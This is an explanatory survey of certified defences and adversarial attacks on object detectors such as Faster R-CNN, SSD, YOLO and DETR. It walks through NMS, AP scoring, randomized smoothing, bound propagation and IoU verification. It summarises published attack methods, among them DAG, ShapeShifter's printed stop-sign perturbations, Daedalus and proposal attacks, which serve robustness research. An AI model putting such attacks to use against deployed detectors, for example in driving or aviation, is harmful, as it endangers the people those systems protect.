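# Why certified defences for object detectors are hard

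## How object detectors work and what a certificate guarantees

An object detector takes an image and returns a list of rectangles, each with a class label such as "car" or "person" and a confidence score. Engineers use detectors in driving, railways, aviation, medicine and robotics. Like other neural networks, detectors are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are images altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the network's output is wrong. For image classifiers, which give one label to a whole image, researchers have defences that come with a certificate, a proof that no alteration below a stated size will change the label. Certificates for detectors are much scarcer, partly because of the way a detector produces its list.

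### One image through Faster R-CNN

Faster R-CNN is the standard example of a two-stage detector, in which one network proposes regions that may hold an object and a second network classifies them. In *Faster R-CNN*, Ren, He and colleagues (2015) use a 1000 × 600 pixel photograph as an example. The backbone, a stack of convolutional layers (13 in one version), first turns the pixels into a coarser grid of features that both stages use. Neighbouring grid positions are 16 pixels apart, so the grid has about 60 × 40 = 2,400 positions.

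At every position a small region proposal network considers nine anchors, which are fixed reference boxes in three sizes and three shapes. That makes roughly 20,000 anchors for the photograph. For each one the network outputs an objectness score, its estimate of the probability that an object of any class is there, and four offsets that move and stretch the anchor to fit. If the anchor has centre (xₐ, yₐ), width wₐ and height hₐ, the offsets t produce a candidate box with

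x = xₐ + wₐ·tₓ,  y = yₐ + hₐ·t_y,  w = wₐ·exp(t_w),  h = hₐ·exp(t_h).

An offset tₓ of 0.1 therefore shifts an anchor 128 pixels wide by about 13 pixels and an anchor 512 pixels wide by about 51. A proof that bounds the offsets must then carry those bounds through a multiplication and an exponential to bound the box.

Most of the candidates overlap heavily. The detector reduces their number by non-maximum suppression (NMS), which keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes the boxes that overlap it too much, and repeats with the rest. About 2,000 region proposals remain, and at test time the 300 with the highest scores go on to the second stage. The ranking affects accuracy. When Ren and colleagues passed on only the 100 highest-scoring proposals, accuracy was 55.1% on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard benchmark. It fell to 44.6% when they removed the scores and drew 100 proposals at random.

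Proposals vary in size, but the second stage needs an input of fixed size. RoI pooling, as described in *Fast R-CNN* (Girshick, 2015), produces one by dividing the part of the feature map inside the proposal into a grid of, say, 7 × 7 cells and keeping the largest value in each cell for each channel. Further layers turn the result into K + 1 probabilities, one for each of K classes and one for "background", and into four more offsets per class that refine the box.

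The output of RoI pooling depends on the image through both the feature values and the edges of the rectangle that selects them. If a small change to the pixels moves an edge, different features are pooled. Ren and colleagues left the dependence on the edges out of their training because including it requires a pooling step that is differentiable in the box coordinates, which they call a nontrivial problem.

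Finally, the detector drops boxes whose class score is below a threshold and runs NMS again, separately for each class. The user chooses the threshold, which affects how many boxes the detector returns. Bose and Aarabi (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Face Detectors using Neural Net based Constrained Optimization*, ran a Faster R-CNN face detector on 600 unaltered faces. It found 599 at a threshold of 0.5 and 563 at 0.99.

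### One-stage detectors

One-stage detectors omit the proposal network and RoI pooling, and predict classes and boxes in a single pass. *SSD* (Liu, Anguelov and colleagues, 2015) applies small filters to six feature maps of different resolutions. For a 300 × 300 image, it outputs class scores and four offsets for each of 8,732 anchors, called default boxes in the paper. It then discards scores below 0.01, applies NMS within each class and keeps the 200 highest-scoring detections. The original YOLO, introduced in *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015), has no anchors. It divides the image into a 7 × 7 grid and predicts two boxes per cell, 98 in total. NMS added only 2 to 3 percentage points to its accuracy.

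Some recent YOLO versions do without NMS too. *YOLO26* (2026), an analysis of the YOLO family, lists YOLOv10 (2024) and YOLO26 (2026) as free of it. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026) reports that most convolutional detectors still rely on NMS, and that YOLO26 itself has two output heads. One is trained to give a single box per object and needs no NMS. The other is conventional, and is meant for users who want the highest accuracy and can accept the extra time.

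A one-stage design makes a proof easier because it doesn't crop features with a rectangle that itself depends on the image. The proof must still handle the score threshold and, in most designs, NMS.

### Scoring a list of boxes

Intersection over union (IoU) is the usual measure of how well two boxes agree. It is the area they share divided by the total area they cover together. Suppose an object fills a 100 × 100 pixel square and the predicted box is the right size but sits 20 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 8,000 pixels and cover 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67. At 40 pixels, the IoU is 6,000/14,000, or 0.43. A common rule counts a box as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5, which allows a sideways shift of up to a third of the object's width. That is 33 pixels for this object and fewer than 7 for one that is 20 pixels wide. Redmon and colleagues likewise note that in their own system,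 an error that is harmless in a large box can make a small one inaccurate.

Scoring the whole list takes two further quantities. Precision is the share of the returned boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of the real objects that the detector found. *End-to-end training of object class detectors for mean average precision* (2016) sets out the matching rule: each detection goes to the real object it overlaps most, the highest-scoring detection on each object counts as correct, and any duplicate counts as false. One then goes down the list in order of score and computes precision and recall at each step. Take a test set with three cars and a detector that returns four boxes for the class "car":

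| Rank | Score | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | yes | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.80 | no | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.70 | yes | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.30 | no | 0.50 | 0.67 |

Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall, where each precision is replaced by the highest precision at that recall or any higher recall. Here precision is 1 for the first third of the recall axis and 0.67 for the second third. It is 0 for the last third because the detector never found the third car. The AP is 1/3 + 2/9, or 0.56.

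Now suppose an attacker raises the score of the false box in second place from 0.80 to 0.97 and changes nothing else. Every box keeps its position and label, but the false box moves to first place, and the AP drops to 0.44. AP depends on the order of the scores across the test set as well as on the boxes themselves.

mAP is the mean of AP over all classes. Benchmarks differ in how accurately a predicted box must be placed. PASCAL VOC uses a single IoU threshold of 0.5, while COCO, a larger benchmark, averages over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, according to *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (2018). *Probabilistic Object Detection* (2018) defines the full COCO score as an average over IoU thresholds, classes and recall levels.

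### What the attacker may change

No defence can hold against an attacker who may replace the whole image, so every guarantee comes with a perturbation budget. *LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent et al., 2026) defines the allowed changes to an image x as all δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε for which x + δ is still a valid image, with pixel values between 0 and 1. The choice of p determines what kind of change counts as small.

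Under an ℓ2 budget, the square root of the sum of squared changes must not exceed ε. The attacker can concentrate the change on a few pixels or spread it thinly over many. With ε = 1, an attacker could change one pixel by 255 brightness levels, 100 pixels by 25 levels or 1,000 pixels by 8 (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*). Under an ℓ∞ budget, no single value may change by more than ε, but all of them may change at once. The two budgets are hard to compare. On a 300 × 300 colour image, changing every value by 8 levels gives an ℓ2 norm of about 16, far beyond the radii that Cohen and colleagues certify.

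A patch budget limits the area an attacker can change but not the content, as with a printed sticker. Turning a 30 × 30 patch from black to white on the same image produces a change with an ℓ2 norm of about 52. A certificate for small ℓ2 changes therefore doesn't protect against a visible patch, and patches need separate proofs. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that rotating or shifting the picture usually falls outside all these budgets.

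### Surviving attacks and ruling them out

An empirical defence is one that has withstood the attacks people have tried on it. The most successful is adversarial training, in which the developer generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the network to handle them. Tests of an empirical defence cover only the attacks tried, and Cohen and colleagues note that stronger attackers later broke many such defences.

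A certificate covers every perturbation within the budget, including ones nobody has thought of. Certification methods are either exact or conservative. An exact method determines whether a harmful perturbation exists. A conservative method either proves that none exists or is inconclusive, sometimes even when the network is safe. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues found no exact method that scaled beyond networks of about 100,000 activations, so certificates for larger networks have been conservative.

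A certificate guarantees only that the output stays the same, and that output may be wrong. Cullen and colleagues give the example of a classifier that returns the same class for every input with an average vote of 0.75, which is certified everywhere but useless. They also stress that a certificate does not show whether an attacker has already altered the image. Certified accuracy avoids the first problem by counting only test images on which the prediction is both correct and provably stable. The corresponding measure for detectors is certified AP, a guaranteed lower bound on AP under any perturbation within the budget.

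### Two ways to certify a classifier

Randomized smoothing replaces a classifier f by a new one, g. To classify an image, g adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of it, runs f on each copy and returns the most frequent answer. Let pA be the probability that f returns the leading class on a noisy copy, and pB the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that g returns the same class for every perturbation whose ℓ2 norm is below

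R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For pA = 0.9, pB = 0.1 and σ = 0.25, the two inverse values are 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.125 × 2.56, or about 0.32. An attacker with that budget could change one pixel by about 80 brightness levels, or 100 pixels by 8.

Shifting the image by δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. The proof is based on the worst case, which is the classifier that gives class A least often on the shifted cloud, among all those that give A with probability at least pA on the original cloud. With two classes, this classifier's decision boundary is a flat plane at right angles to δ, and its probability of answering A falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖₂/σ). In the example, a perturbation of norm 0.2 leaves a probability of at least Φ(1.28 − 0.8), or about 0.68, so A still wins. At norm 0.32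 the bound reaches one half, and A is no longer guaranteed to win.

Since the argument treats f as a black box, f can be a network of any size or design. This generality also limits the method. Cohen and colleagues proved that pA and pB alone cannot guarantee a larger radius. The guarantee applies only to g, and f may remain as fragile as before. Because the probabilities are estimated by sampling, the certificate holds with high probability, and taking more samples can bring that probability as close to 1 as the user wants. The noise also reduces accuracy. On ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes, the best smoothed classifier for radius 0.5 had 67% ordinary accuracy and 49% certified accuracy. For radius 3.0 the figures were 44% and 12%.

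Bound propagation computes, layer by layer, a range that contains every value the network could reach. A toy network with two pixel values, x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.2, illustrates this. One layer computes h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 0.6). The score of class A is 2h₁ and the score of class B is h₂, so the unaltered image scores 0.6 for A and 0.1 for B.

If the attacker can change each pixel value by up to 0.05, x₁ lies in [0.45, 0.55] and x₂ in [0.15, 0.25]. The difference x₁ − x₂ is at least 0.45 − 0.25 and at most 0.55 − 0.15, so h₁ lies in [0.2, 0.4]. The sum lies in [0.6, 0.8], so h₂ lies in [0, 0.2]. Class A scores at least 0.4 and class B at most 0.2. No permitted change can make B outscore A, so the image is certified.

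With a budget of 0.1, the same calculation puts A's score in [0.2, 1.0] and B's in [0, 0.3]. The ranges overlap, so the method cannot certify the network, even though it is safe here as well. A's score reaches its minimum of 0.2 only when x₁ = 0.4, and B's score reaches its maximum of 0.3 only when x₁ = 0.6, but x₁ cannot take both values at once. The method misses this because it computes each interval separately, ignoring that both units depend on the same pixels.

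This slack can build up from layer to layer in a deep network. Linear bounds, which keep part of the dependence on the input, are usually tighter than plain intervals, but they take more computation as the network grows. In 2025, Cullen and colleagues still judged both kinds of bound infeasible for complex architectures or high-dimensional data. Both also tend to need a special training loss to keep the bounds narrow.

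### From one margin to a whole list

Although the two methods differ, both end by checking a single margin to confirm that class A stays ahead of its closest rival. One margin is enough because a classifier gives only one answer.

When a detector finds a car and two pedestrians, much more has to stay correct. Each object's box must score above the threshold, survive NMS, keep its label and stay close enough to the object to pass the IoU test. None of the thousands of other candidates may become a false box. Attacks exist for most of these conditions. Lébé and colleagues use an established suite with vanishing attacks, which erase objects, fabrication attacks, which create false ones, and mislabelling attacks. They add an attack on the localization loss, the part of the training objective that concerns box positions.

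The number of outputs alone makes a detector hard to certify. With 20 classes and a background class, SSD produces 21 scores and four offsets for each of its 8,732 anchors, or about 218,000 numbers, and the final list depends on comparisons among them. Partial guarantees are possible, but they are easy to misread. A proof that the car will stay on the list with the right label and position is a guarantee about recall but not precision, because false boxes may still appear next to the car.

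In *Detection as Regression*, Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020) presented what they believed to be the first certified defence for object detectors. They knew of only one earlier paper on defending detectors, and suggested three likely reasons for the lack of work: the multi-stage pipeline is hard to analyse, detectors take far more resources to train than classifiers, and the box coordinates are regression outputs, to which many defences designed for classifiers do not readily apply.

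These obstacles affect some methods more than others. The pipeline is a direct problem for bound propagation, which needs a valid bound for each operation, including sorting and deletion. The computation needed for training is mainly a problem for defences that retrain the detector. Smoothing can avoid both problems because it can be applied to an already trained detector and uses only the detector's outputs. Chiang and colleagues took this approach, but they still had to handle regression outputs. A vote among noisy copies of the image works for labels, but not for box edges, which can lie anywhere across the image. A few wild predictions can also shift an average a long way, so they smoothed with the median.

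Six years later, in July 2026, Lébé and colleagues described certified defences for object detection as "still at an early stage", and said that IoU matching, NMS and box regression make formal guarantees difficult. Their approach limits how fast a network's output can change as its input changes, which can yield certificates for classifiers. They chose SSD partly because region proposals and RoI pooling are harder to control in this way. Even in SSD, they left the box-regression head unconstrained and NMS unchanged. They evaluated the detector by attacking it and did not offer certificates.

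## How region proposals complicate attacks

When a detector has no certificate, the main evidence for its robustness is that attacks on it have failed. That evidence is weak if the attacks are weak, and attacks that work on classifiers do not carry over directly to a detector with region proposals.

The usual attack on a classifier follows a gradient. The attacker chooses a loss that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse, computes how a small change in each pixel would affect the loss, changes the pixels to increase it, and repeats, staying within the perturbation budget. The best-known version, projected gradient descent (PGD), requires white-box access, meaning the attacker knows the network's structure and weights. A black-box attacker lacks this knowledge and often computes the perturbation on a substitute network, hoping it will transfer to the target.

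A classifier produces one set of class scores per image, while Faster R-CNN produces one per proposal, and many proposals may cover the same car. Bose and Aarabi point out that an attacker who fools only some of these proposals may achieve nothing, because the detector can still find the object through another. They trained a network to produce perturbations that fool all the proposals at once. At a threshold of 0.7, the number of faces their detector found fell from 597 to 3.

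Pruning by non-maximum suppression (NMS) makes the attacker's search harder. Suppose three heavily overlapping boxes cover a car, with scores of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.60. NMS keeps the first and deletes the other two, so the output contains one car at 0.90, and its gradient depends only on the first box. If the attacker follows that gradient until the first score falls to 0.70 and the other scores haven't changed, NMS keeps the second box instead. The attacker has used part of the perturbation budget, and the output still contains a car at 0.85.

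The proposals also change with the image. Write the attacker's loss as L(x, r), where x is the image and r = r(x) is the set of proposals that the first stage derives from it. By the chain rule,

dL/dx = ∂L/∂x + (∂L/∂r)(∂r/∂x).

The gradient an attacker uses has two terms. The first covers how the scores change while the proposed rectangles stay fixed, and standard software computes it easily. The second covers the effect of moving the rectangles or exchanging one for another. Movement is awkward enough to differentiate that Ren and colleagues left it out of their training, and exchange is worse. As long as no two scores swap ranks and no overlap crosses the NMS threshold, a small change to the image leaves the selection of rectangles unchanged, and the derivative is zero. When either happens, the selection jumps and there is no derivative. An attacker who relies on the gradient therefore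 can't tell when a jump is near.

### Attacks on Faster R-CNN in 2017 and 2018

In 2017 there were reasons to doubt that anyone could fool a detector reliably. Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) suggested in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* that RoI pooling might disrupt adversarial patterns by resizing the features. They also noted that Faster R-CNN still detected stop signs that another group had altered to fool a classifier. That group had first cropped the signs out of the video frames, so their attack did not have to work on boxes chosen by a detector.

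Lu and colleagues filmed 22 approaches to stop signs and took five frames from each. They used 12 of the videos to search for a single pattern that would lower the average stop-sign score across all the frames, and kept five for the final test. A tiny change was enough to make the detector miss the sign in a single image, but a pattern that worked from many distances and angles had to alter the sign visibly. The patterns also fooled YOLO 9000, a one-stage detector not used in the search. When the researchers printed three patterns on paper and stuck them to a real sign, two worked only occasionally. The third, the most extreme, did better, though they suspected that poor contrast with a tree behind the sign had helped.

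The search stalled whenever they took large steps along the gradient, so they took hundreds or thousands of very small ones. Part of their explanation also applies to classifiers. A typical network divides the space of possible images into a huge number of cells and is linear within each. Training makes the output roughly constant over large regions, so the slope has to keep changing from cell to cell, and the gradient at one point is a poor guide to the output further away.

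*Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2017) deals with the number of proposals directly. Two corners fix a box, so an image with K pixels has on the order of K² possible boxes. The paper's attack, Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), assigns a wrong label to every proposal that covers an object. It then lowers the gap between the scores of the right and wrong labels, summed over the proposals that the detector still classifies correctly.

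An attack can make the detector misclassify the proposals made for the original image, but the altered image may produce different ones, which the detector may classify correctly. Xie and colleagues addressed this by attacking far more proposals than the detector would normally keep. They raised the overlap limit for non-maximum suppression in the proposal network from 0.70 to 0.90, which increased the average number of proposals from about 300 to about 3,000. Almost any new proposal was then only a few pixels away from one that the attack had already caused the detector to misclassify. Attacking denser sets of proposals reduced the detector's accuracy further.

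On PASCAL VOC 2007, the DAG attack reduced the mAP of one Faster R-CNN from 69.1% to 5.9%. Shuffling the rows and columns of the same perturbations left mAP at 68.7%, so the damage came from the pattern of the perturbations rather than their size. The perturbations transferred well to a network with the same architecture but different training data, where mAP fell from 61.1% to 22.2%. They hardly transferred to a different architecture, where mAP fell from 69.1% to 66.0%.

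*ShapeShifter* (Chen, Cornelius and colleagues, 2018), which attacks stop-sign detection, handles the changing proposals differently. In each round it reruns the proposal network on the current image and prunes the proposals as usual. It then treats the remaining proposals as constants while it computes the gradient of their average classification loss. This keeps the first term of the chain rule above and drops the second. *ShapeShifter* reports that this approximation was good enough in practice.

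ShapeShifter changes only the red part of a stop sign. The researchers printed the altered sign and photographed it indoors from 5 to 40 feet away, at angles of up to 60 degrees. With their most conspicuous version, Faster R-CNN took the sign for a person 87% of the time, counting only cases where "person" scored higher than every other detected class, including "stop sign".

These attacks all target the class scores. Li, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Adversarial Perturbation on Deep Proposal-based Models*, attacked the proposal network instead. One part of their loss lowers the objectness scores of proposals that cover an object. The other pushes the predicted offsets towards very large values, so that any such proposal that is still kept has the wrong shape. On 3,000 COCO images, the attack lowered a Faster R-CNN's mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 from 59.2% to 5.1%. Random noise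 lowered it by less than one percentage point.

A proof that the second stage labels every proposal correctly under any permitted perturbation would be of little use if an attacker could stop the first stage from proposing the object. Many detectors also share the first stage, so an attack on it can transfer between them. Li and colleagues combined perturbations from five proposal networks and tested the result on R-FCN, a two-stage detector they hadn't used to find the perturbations. Its mAP fell from 60.1% to 47.0%, a much smaller drop than in the white-box case, but the attack required no knowledge of the target.

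### Erasing, inventing and relabelling objects

A detector can fail in more ways than a classifier, and an attacker can choose among them. *TOG* (2020) presents a family of attacks with three goals: vanishing, fabrication and mislabelling. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020) explains that vanishing and fabrication attacks both work on the objectness term of the loss.

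In one example, SSD normally detects a person and the bicycle they are riding. Under the vanishing attack, it detects neither. Under the fabrication attack, it returns many imprecise boxes with high confidence. Under the mislabelling attack, it returns the original boxes with wrong labels, which makes the attack harder to notice from the output. The vanishing attack also has a universal version, which uses a single perturbation, computed in advance, that works on many images.

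The Daedalus attack (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2019) produces false boxes by defeating NMS. Two boxes of the same class, each 100 pixels square with centres 20 pixels apart horizontally, have an IoU of 0.67, so NMS with a limit of 0.5 deletes one. If both shrink to 15 pixels square around the same centres, they no longer touch, and NMS keeps both. Daedalus therefore shrinks the boxes, and it also raises their confidence.

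Wang and colleagues considered penalising the overlap of each pair of boxes directly. YOLOv3, one of their targets, outputs 10,647 boxes per image, which makes up to 57 million pairs, so they also devised a version that only shrinks the boxes and needs less computation. They report that their attack, Daedalus, raised the share of false positives to 99.9% and reduced mAP to 0.

Non-maximum suppression (NMS) is not differentiable, but the Daedalus attack doesn't need its derivative. The scores and box sizes that go into NMS are ordinary network outputs with usable gradients, and the deletion rule is simple enough for an attacker to work out which scores and sizes will get past it. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists a related attack that aims to slow the detector's processing of each image by flooding NMS with extra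 boxes. The delay could disrupt a real-time system even if the final boxes were right.

### Whether detectors are harder to attack than classifiers

Most of the early papers describe detectors as the harder target. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning*, take the opposite view, and write that detectors are "in some sense" easier to attack. A detector's training loss has the form

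L = L_cls + w·L_loc,

where L_cls measures errors in the class labels, L_loc measures errors in the box positions and w is a weight. An attacker can go after either part, and many published attacks have succeeded by raising only one.

Experiments by Nguyen and colleagues give this view some support. They ran TOG on 5,000 COCO images, allowing changes of up to 10 brightness levels per value and ten rounds of updates. The untargeted version, which accepts any error, cut the mAP of Faster R-CNN by 56% of its original value, and the vanishing version, which tries to erase objects, cut it by 31%. On YOLOv3, a one-stage detector, the cuts were about 60% and 39%. These somewhat larger cuts fit an earlier finding cited in the survey that two-stage detectors are harder to attack. But the gap is modest and the two detectors also have different backbones, so it can't be attributed to the proposals alone.

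The evidence for the older view is also mixed. Xie and colleagues judged detection harder to attack than semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel. But their attack, DAG, took more rounds on detection with only one of the two types of backbone, averaging about 47 rounds for detection and 32 for segmentation. With the other type, it averaged about 41 for detection and 54 for segmentation.

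Much of the disagreement seems to come from comparing attacks with different goals. An attacker who wants to erase a particular car, or have it labelled a person, has to succeed against every proposal that covers it. But an attacker can lower average precision (AP) by causing any missed object, wrong label, displaced box or false detection. A certificate for AP has to rule out all of these, so Chen and colleagues' pessimistic view is the relevant one for certification.

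The same paper also describes how the gradients of L_cls and L_loc, which differ in scale and often in direction, can partly cancel when an attacker follows their sum. To get strong adversarial examples for training, Chen and colleagues attacked each loss separately and kept whichever image raised the total loss more. A tester who attacks only the total loss may therefore find a weaker perturbation than one who attacks L_cls or L_loc alone, and so overestimate the detector's robustness.

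### When a failed attack proves little

Research on classifiers showed that a failed attack can be badly misleading about how strong a defence is. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine uncertified defences from a single conference, all of which claimed to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which deny the attacker a useful gradient but don't remove the harmful perturbations. Using attacks designed to overcome this, the researchers broke six of the seven completely and one partly. Four fell to 0% accuracy under perturbations of the size they claimed to resist.

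"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" distinguishes three causes of obfuscated gradients. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because some operation is not differentiable or is numerically unstable. Stochastic gradients come from randomness in the defence, which makes a gradient computed from one random draw a poor estimate. Vanishing or exploding gradients arise in very deep computations, where the values become too small or too large to use.

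Ranking and NMS can shatter a detector's gradients even without an added defence. An attack that differentiates through the final list can therefore get stuck, and a developer who sees it fail may wrongly conclude that the detector is robust. To get around shattered gradients, Athalye and colleagues propose using the real operation to compute the output and a similar, differentiable one to compute the gradient. ShapeShifter takes a comparable approach, pruning the proposals exactly and then holding them constant. These gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more rounds and may not find a perturbation even if one exists.

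A detector's AP under attack is an upper bound on its AP under the worst permitted perturbation, and its certified AP is a lower bound. If a detector scored 40% AP under the best known attack and had a certified AP of 10%, its worst-case AP could be anywhere from 10% to 40%.

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of obfuscated gradients:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one.
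- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation fails on some images.
- Random search finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- A larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful.

Passing these checks doesn't prove that a defence is robust. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers have come to treat the list as a sufficient test, although it doesn't capture every case.

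Two of the warning signs appear in the evaluation by Nguyen and colleagues, even though the detectors had no defence. An attack called EBAD cut the mAP of Faster R-CNN by 24.3% after one round but by only 22.4% after ten. They suggest this is because EBAD borrows a method designed for classifiers. They also observed that later rounds shrank the average change from 10 brightness levels to about 5. The weakness was in the attack, but a developer who looked only at the ten-round score could have attributed the smaller drop to the detector.

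The second sign concerns DETR, a detection transformer. It uses attention, which lets each part of the image representation draw on all the others, and it predicts boxes directly, without anchors or NMS. In a test on 500 images, EBAD with full access to DETR cut its mAP by 8.0%, while perturbations computed on RetinaNet, an unrelated one-stage detector, cut it by 8.8%. A difference that small could be chance, but full access should have given a clear advantage. It did for a version of YOLOv3 in the same test, where the white-box attack cut mAP by 43.4%, the largest fall among the seven detectors. Transferred perturbations cut that detector's mAP by 4.4% on average, the smallest fall, so a test using only transferred attacks would have ranked it as the most robust.

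Nguyen and colleagues read the low white-box figure for DETR as a sign of relative robustness, but other work suggests that the attack was poorly suited to DETR. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers* (2024) adapted three standard classifier attacks, including PGD, to DETR models and found them highly vulnerable. Contrary to the authors' expectations, attention gave no extra protection. The perturbations transferred poorly to Faster R-CNN.

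*Corrupting Attention* (2026) attacks the attention mechanism in transformer detectors instead of their output. With the same ℓ∞ budget, the strongest earlier attack left several objects detected, while the new one made the detections collapse. Anyone who tested these detectors with the earlier attack would have overestimated their robustness, even though they need neither region proposals nor NMS.

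## Bounding the predicted box and its overlap with the object

A formal verifier is a program that proves properties of a network, often by bound propagation. For a classifier, the verifier is almost finished once it has computed an interval for each class score. A detector's outputs describe boxes, so the verifier must also work out how badly a box within the computed intervals could fit the object.

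Suppose an object fills a 100 × 100 pixel square and the predicted box fits it exactly on the unaltered image. A verifier proves that no permitted change moves any edge of the box by more than 10 pixels. In the worst case, all four edges move inward, which leaves an 80 × 80 box inside the object and an IoU of 6,400/10,000, or 0.64. That is above the usual threshold of 0.5, so the verifier can certify the position. For a 30 × 30 object, the same bound allows a 10 × 10 box with an IoU of 100/900, or 0.11, so the verifier can't certify the position.

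If each edge of the predicted box can be off by up to e pixels, the worst-case IoU with a square object of side s pixels is (1 − 2e/s)². This stays above 0.5 only if e is less than about 15% of s, so a 10-pixel bound is enough for squares at least 69 pixels wide. A box that slides sideways as a whole can move by up to a third of its width before its IoU falls to 0.5. The limit on e is stricter because a verifier that has only a separate interval for each edge must allow for all four edges moving inward together.

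### Sixteen boxes to check

The verifier can find the lowest IoU without trying every position of the four edges. Suppose three edges are fixed and the left edge moves right from far outside the object. The box first loses area that doesn't overlap the object, so the IoU rises. Once the edge is inside the object, moving it further reduces the overlap, so the IoU falls. Because the IoU rises and then falls, the worst position for the left edge is always one of its two limits.

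The same is true of the other three edges. Each edge has two limits, so there are 2⁴ = 16 boxes to check, and the lowest IoU among them is the exact minimum. If the intervals are so wide that the left edge could reach the right one, the box can shrink to zero area and the minimum is 0. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024), in *Verification for Object Detection*, derived these rules from the partial derivatives of IoU.

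They compared the exact minimum with a simpler method, which applies interval arithmetic to each operation in the IoU formula. In the 100 × 100 example, the overlap is between 6,400 and 10,000 pixels and the predicted box covers between 6,400 and 14,400. The union is the sum of the two areas minus the overlap, so its upper bound under interval arithmetic is 10,000 + 14,400 − 6,400 = 18,000. Dividing the smallest overlap by the largest union gives 0.36, and the proof fails. No actual box has an IoU that low, because the smallest overlap requires the edges to be at their inner limits, while the largest area requires them to be at their outer limits.

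### Small networks with four outputs

The method of Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, later published as VerifIoU, first uses an existing verifier to bound the four box coordinates, then applies the rules above to turn those intervals into bounds on IoU. They tested it on two small convolutional networks that output only four coordinates. One locates a handwritten digit on a black background, and the other locates the runway in 256 × 256 aerial images from LARD, a dataset of landing approaches.

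The results for runways depend heavily on each step. CROWN uses linear bounds, and CROWN-IBP combines linear bounds with plain intervals, which takes less computation. ε is the ℓ∞ limit on the perturbation. The last three columns give the share of images with a proven IoU of at least 0.5.

| Bounds on the coordinates | Bounds on IoU | ε = 0.0004 | ε = 0.0006 | ε = 0.0008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN-IBP | interval arithmetic | 0% | 0% | 0% |
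| CROWN-IBP | exact | 8.3% | 0% | 0% |
| CROWN | interval arithmetic | 25.0% | 2.8% | 0% |
| CROWN | exact | 97.2% | 75.0% | 27.8% |

Using plain intervals throughout the network certified no boxes. The exact IoU bound added little computing time compared with the first step, so there was no reason to use the looser one. But the perturbation budgets are tiny, since a change of 0.0006 is only about 0.15 of one brightness level if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The attacks on full-size detectors described earlier changed values by up to 10 levels.

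In a sequence of images from one landing approach, the guaranteed IoU under a small brightness change was lowest when the aircraft was far from the runway. In one image it was 0.34. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues describe this as instability of the network. They may be right, but a low bound alone doesn't prove it, because the coordinate intervals may be wider than the true range. A distant runway also occupies few pixels, so the same uncertainty in the coordinates lowers the IoU more.

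Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues also considered a complete landing system, in which a second network receives a crop around the detected runway and locates its corners. Another group had verified such a network for white noise of up to 10⁻⁸, while the detector tolerated 2 × 10⁻⁴. Cohen and colleagues took the smaller number as the tolerance of the whole system, and called this combination naive. The combination would be valid if the crop stayed fixed, but noise that moves the box also moves the crop, so the second network receives a different part of the image.

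Raviv and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification of Object Detection*, wrote the IoU calculation as a network layer so that a verifier could process it with the rest of the network. According to Brückner, Mercado and colleagues (2026), in *IoUCert*, this approach gives loose bounds on the maximum, minimum and division operations. The 2024 experiments again used small models that output four corner coordinates for a single object. Such models have no anchors and no competing boxes, so a proof about them leaves out much of what a real detector does.

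### Keeping the centre and width together

SSD computes a box's centre, width and height from anchors and offsets much as Faster R-CNN does, using an exponential for the width and height. The YOLOv3 version tested in *IoUCert* instead uses the square of a sigmoid, an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1. A verifier based on linear bounds has to enclose these curves between straight lines, which adds slack. Plain intervals add no slack at this step because each function always increases, so the two ends of the offset interval give the exact range of the result.

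Even then, the verifier loses precision when it converts the centre and width into edges. For example, an object might span pixels 0 to 100 in both directions, with an anchor that matches it exactly. If the verifier has proved that the horizontal offset tₓ lies within ±0.1 and the width offset t_w within ±0.2, the centre is between 40 and 60, and the width, 100·exp(t_w), is between 82 and 122. Subtracting half the width from the centre puts the left edge between −21 and 19, and adding it puts the right edge between 81 and 121.

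If the verifier treats those edges as independent, it must allow for a box from 19 to 81, which is 62 pixels wide. The network cannot produce that box, since its boxes are never less than 82 pixels wide. A left edge at 19 requires the centre to be at 60, while a right edge at 81 requires it to be at 40. With the same bounds in the vertical direction, independent edges give a worst-case IoU of 0.38, which is below the threshold. The worst box that the offsets allow runs from 19 to 101 in each direction and has an IoU of 0.65.

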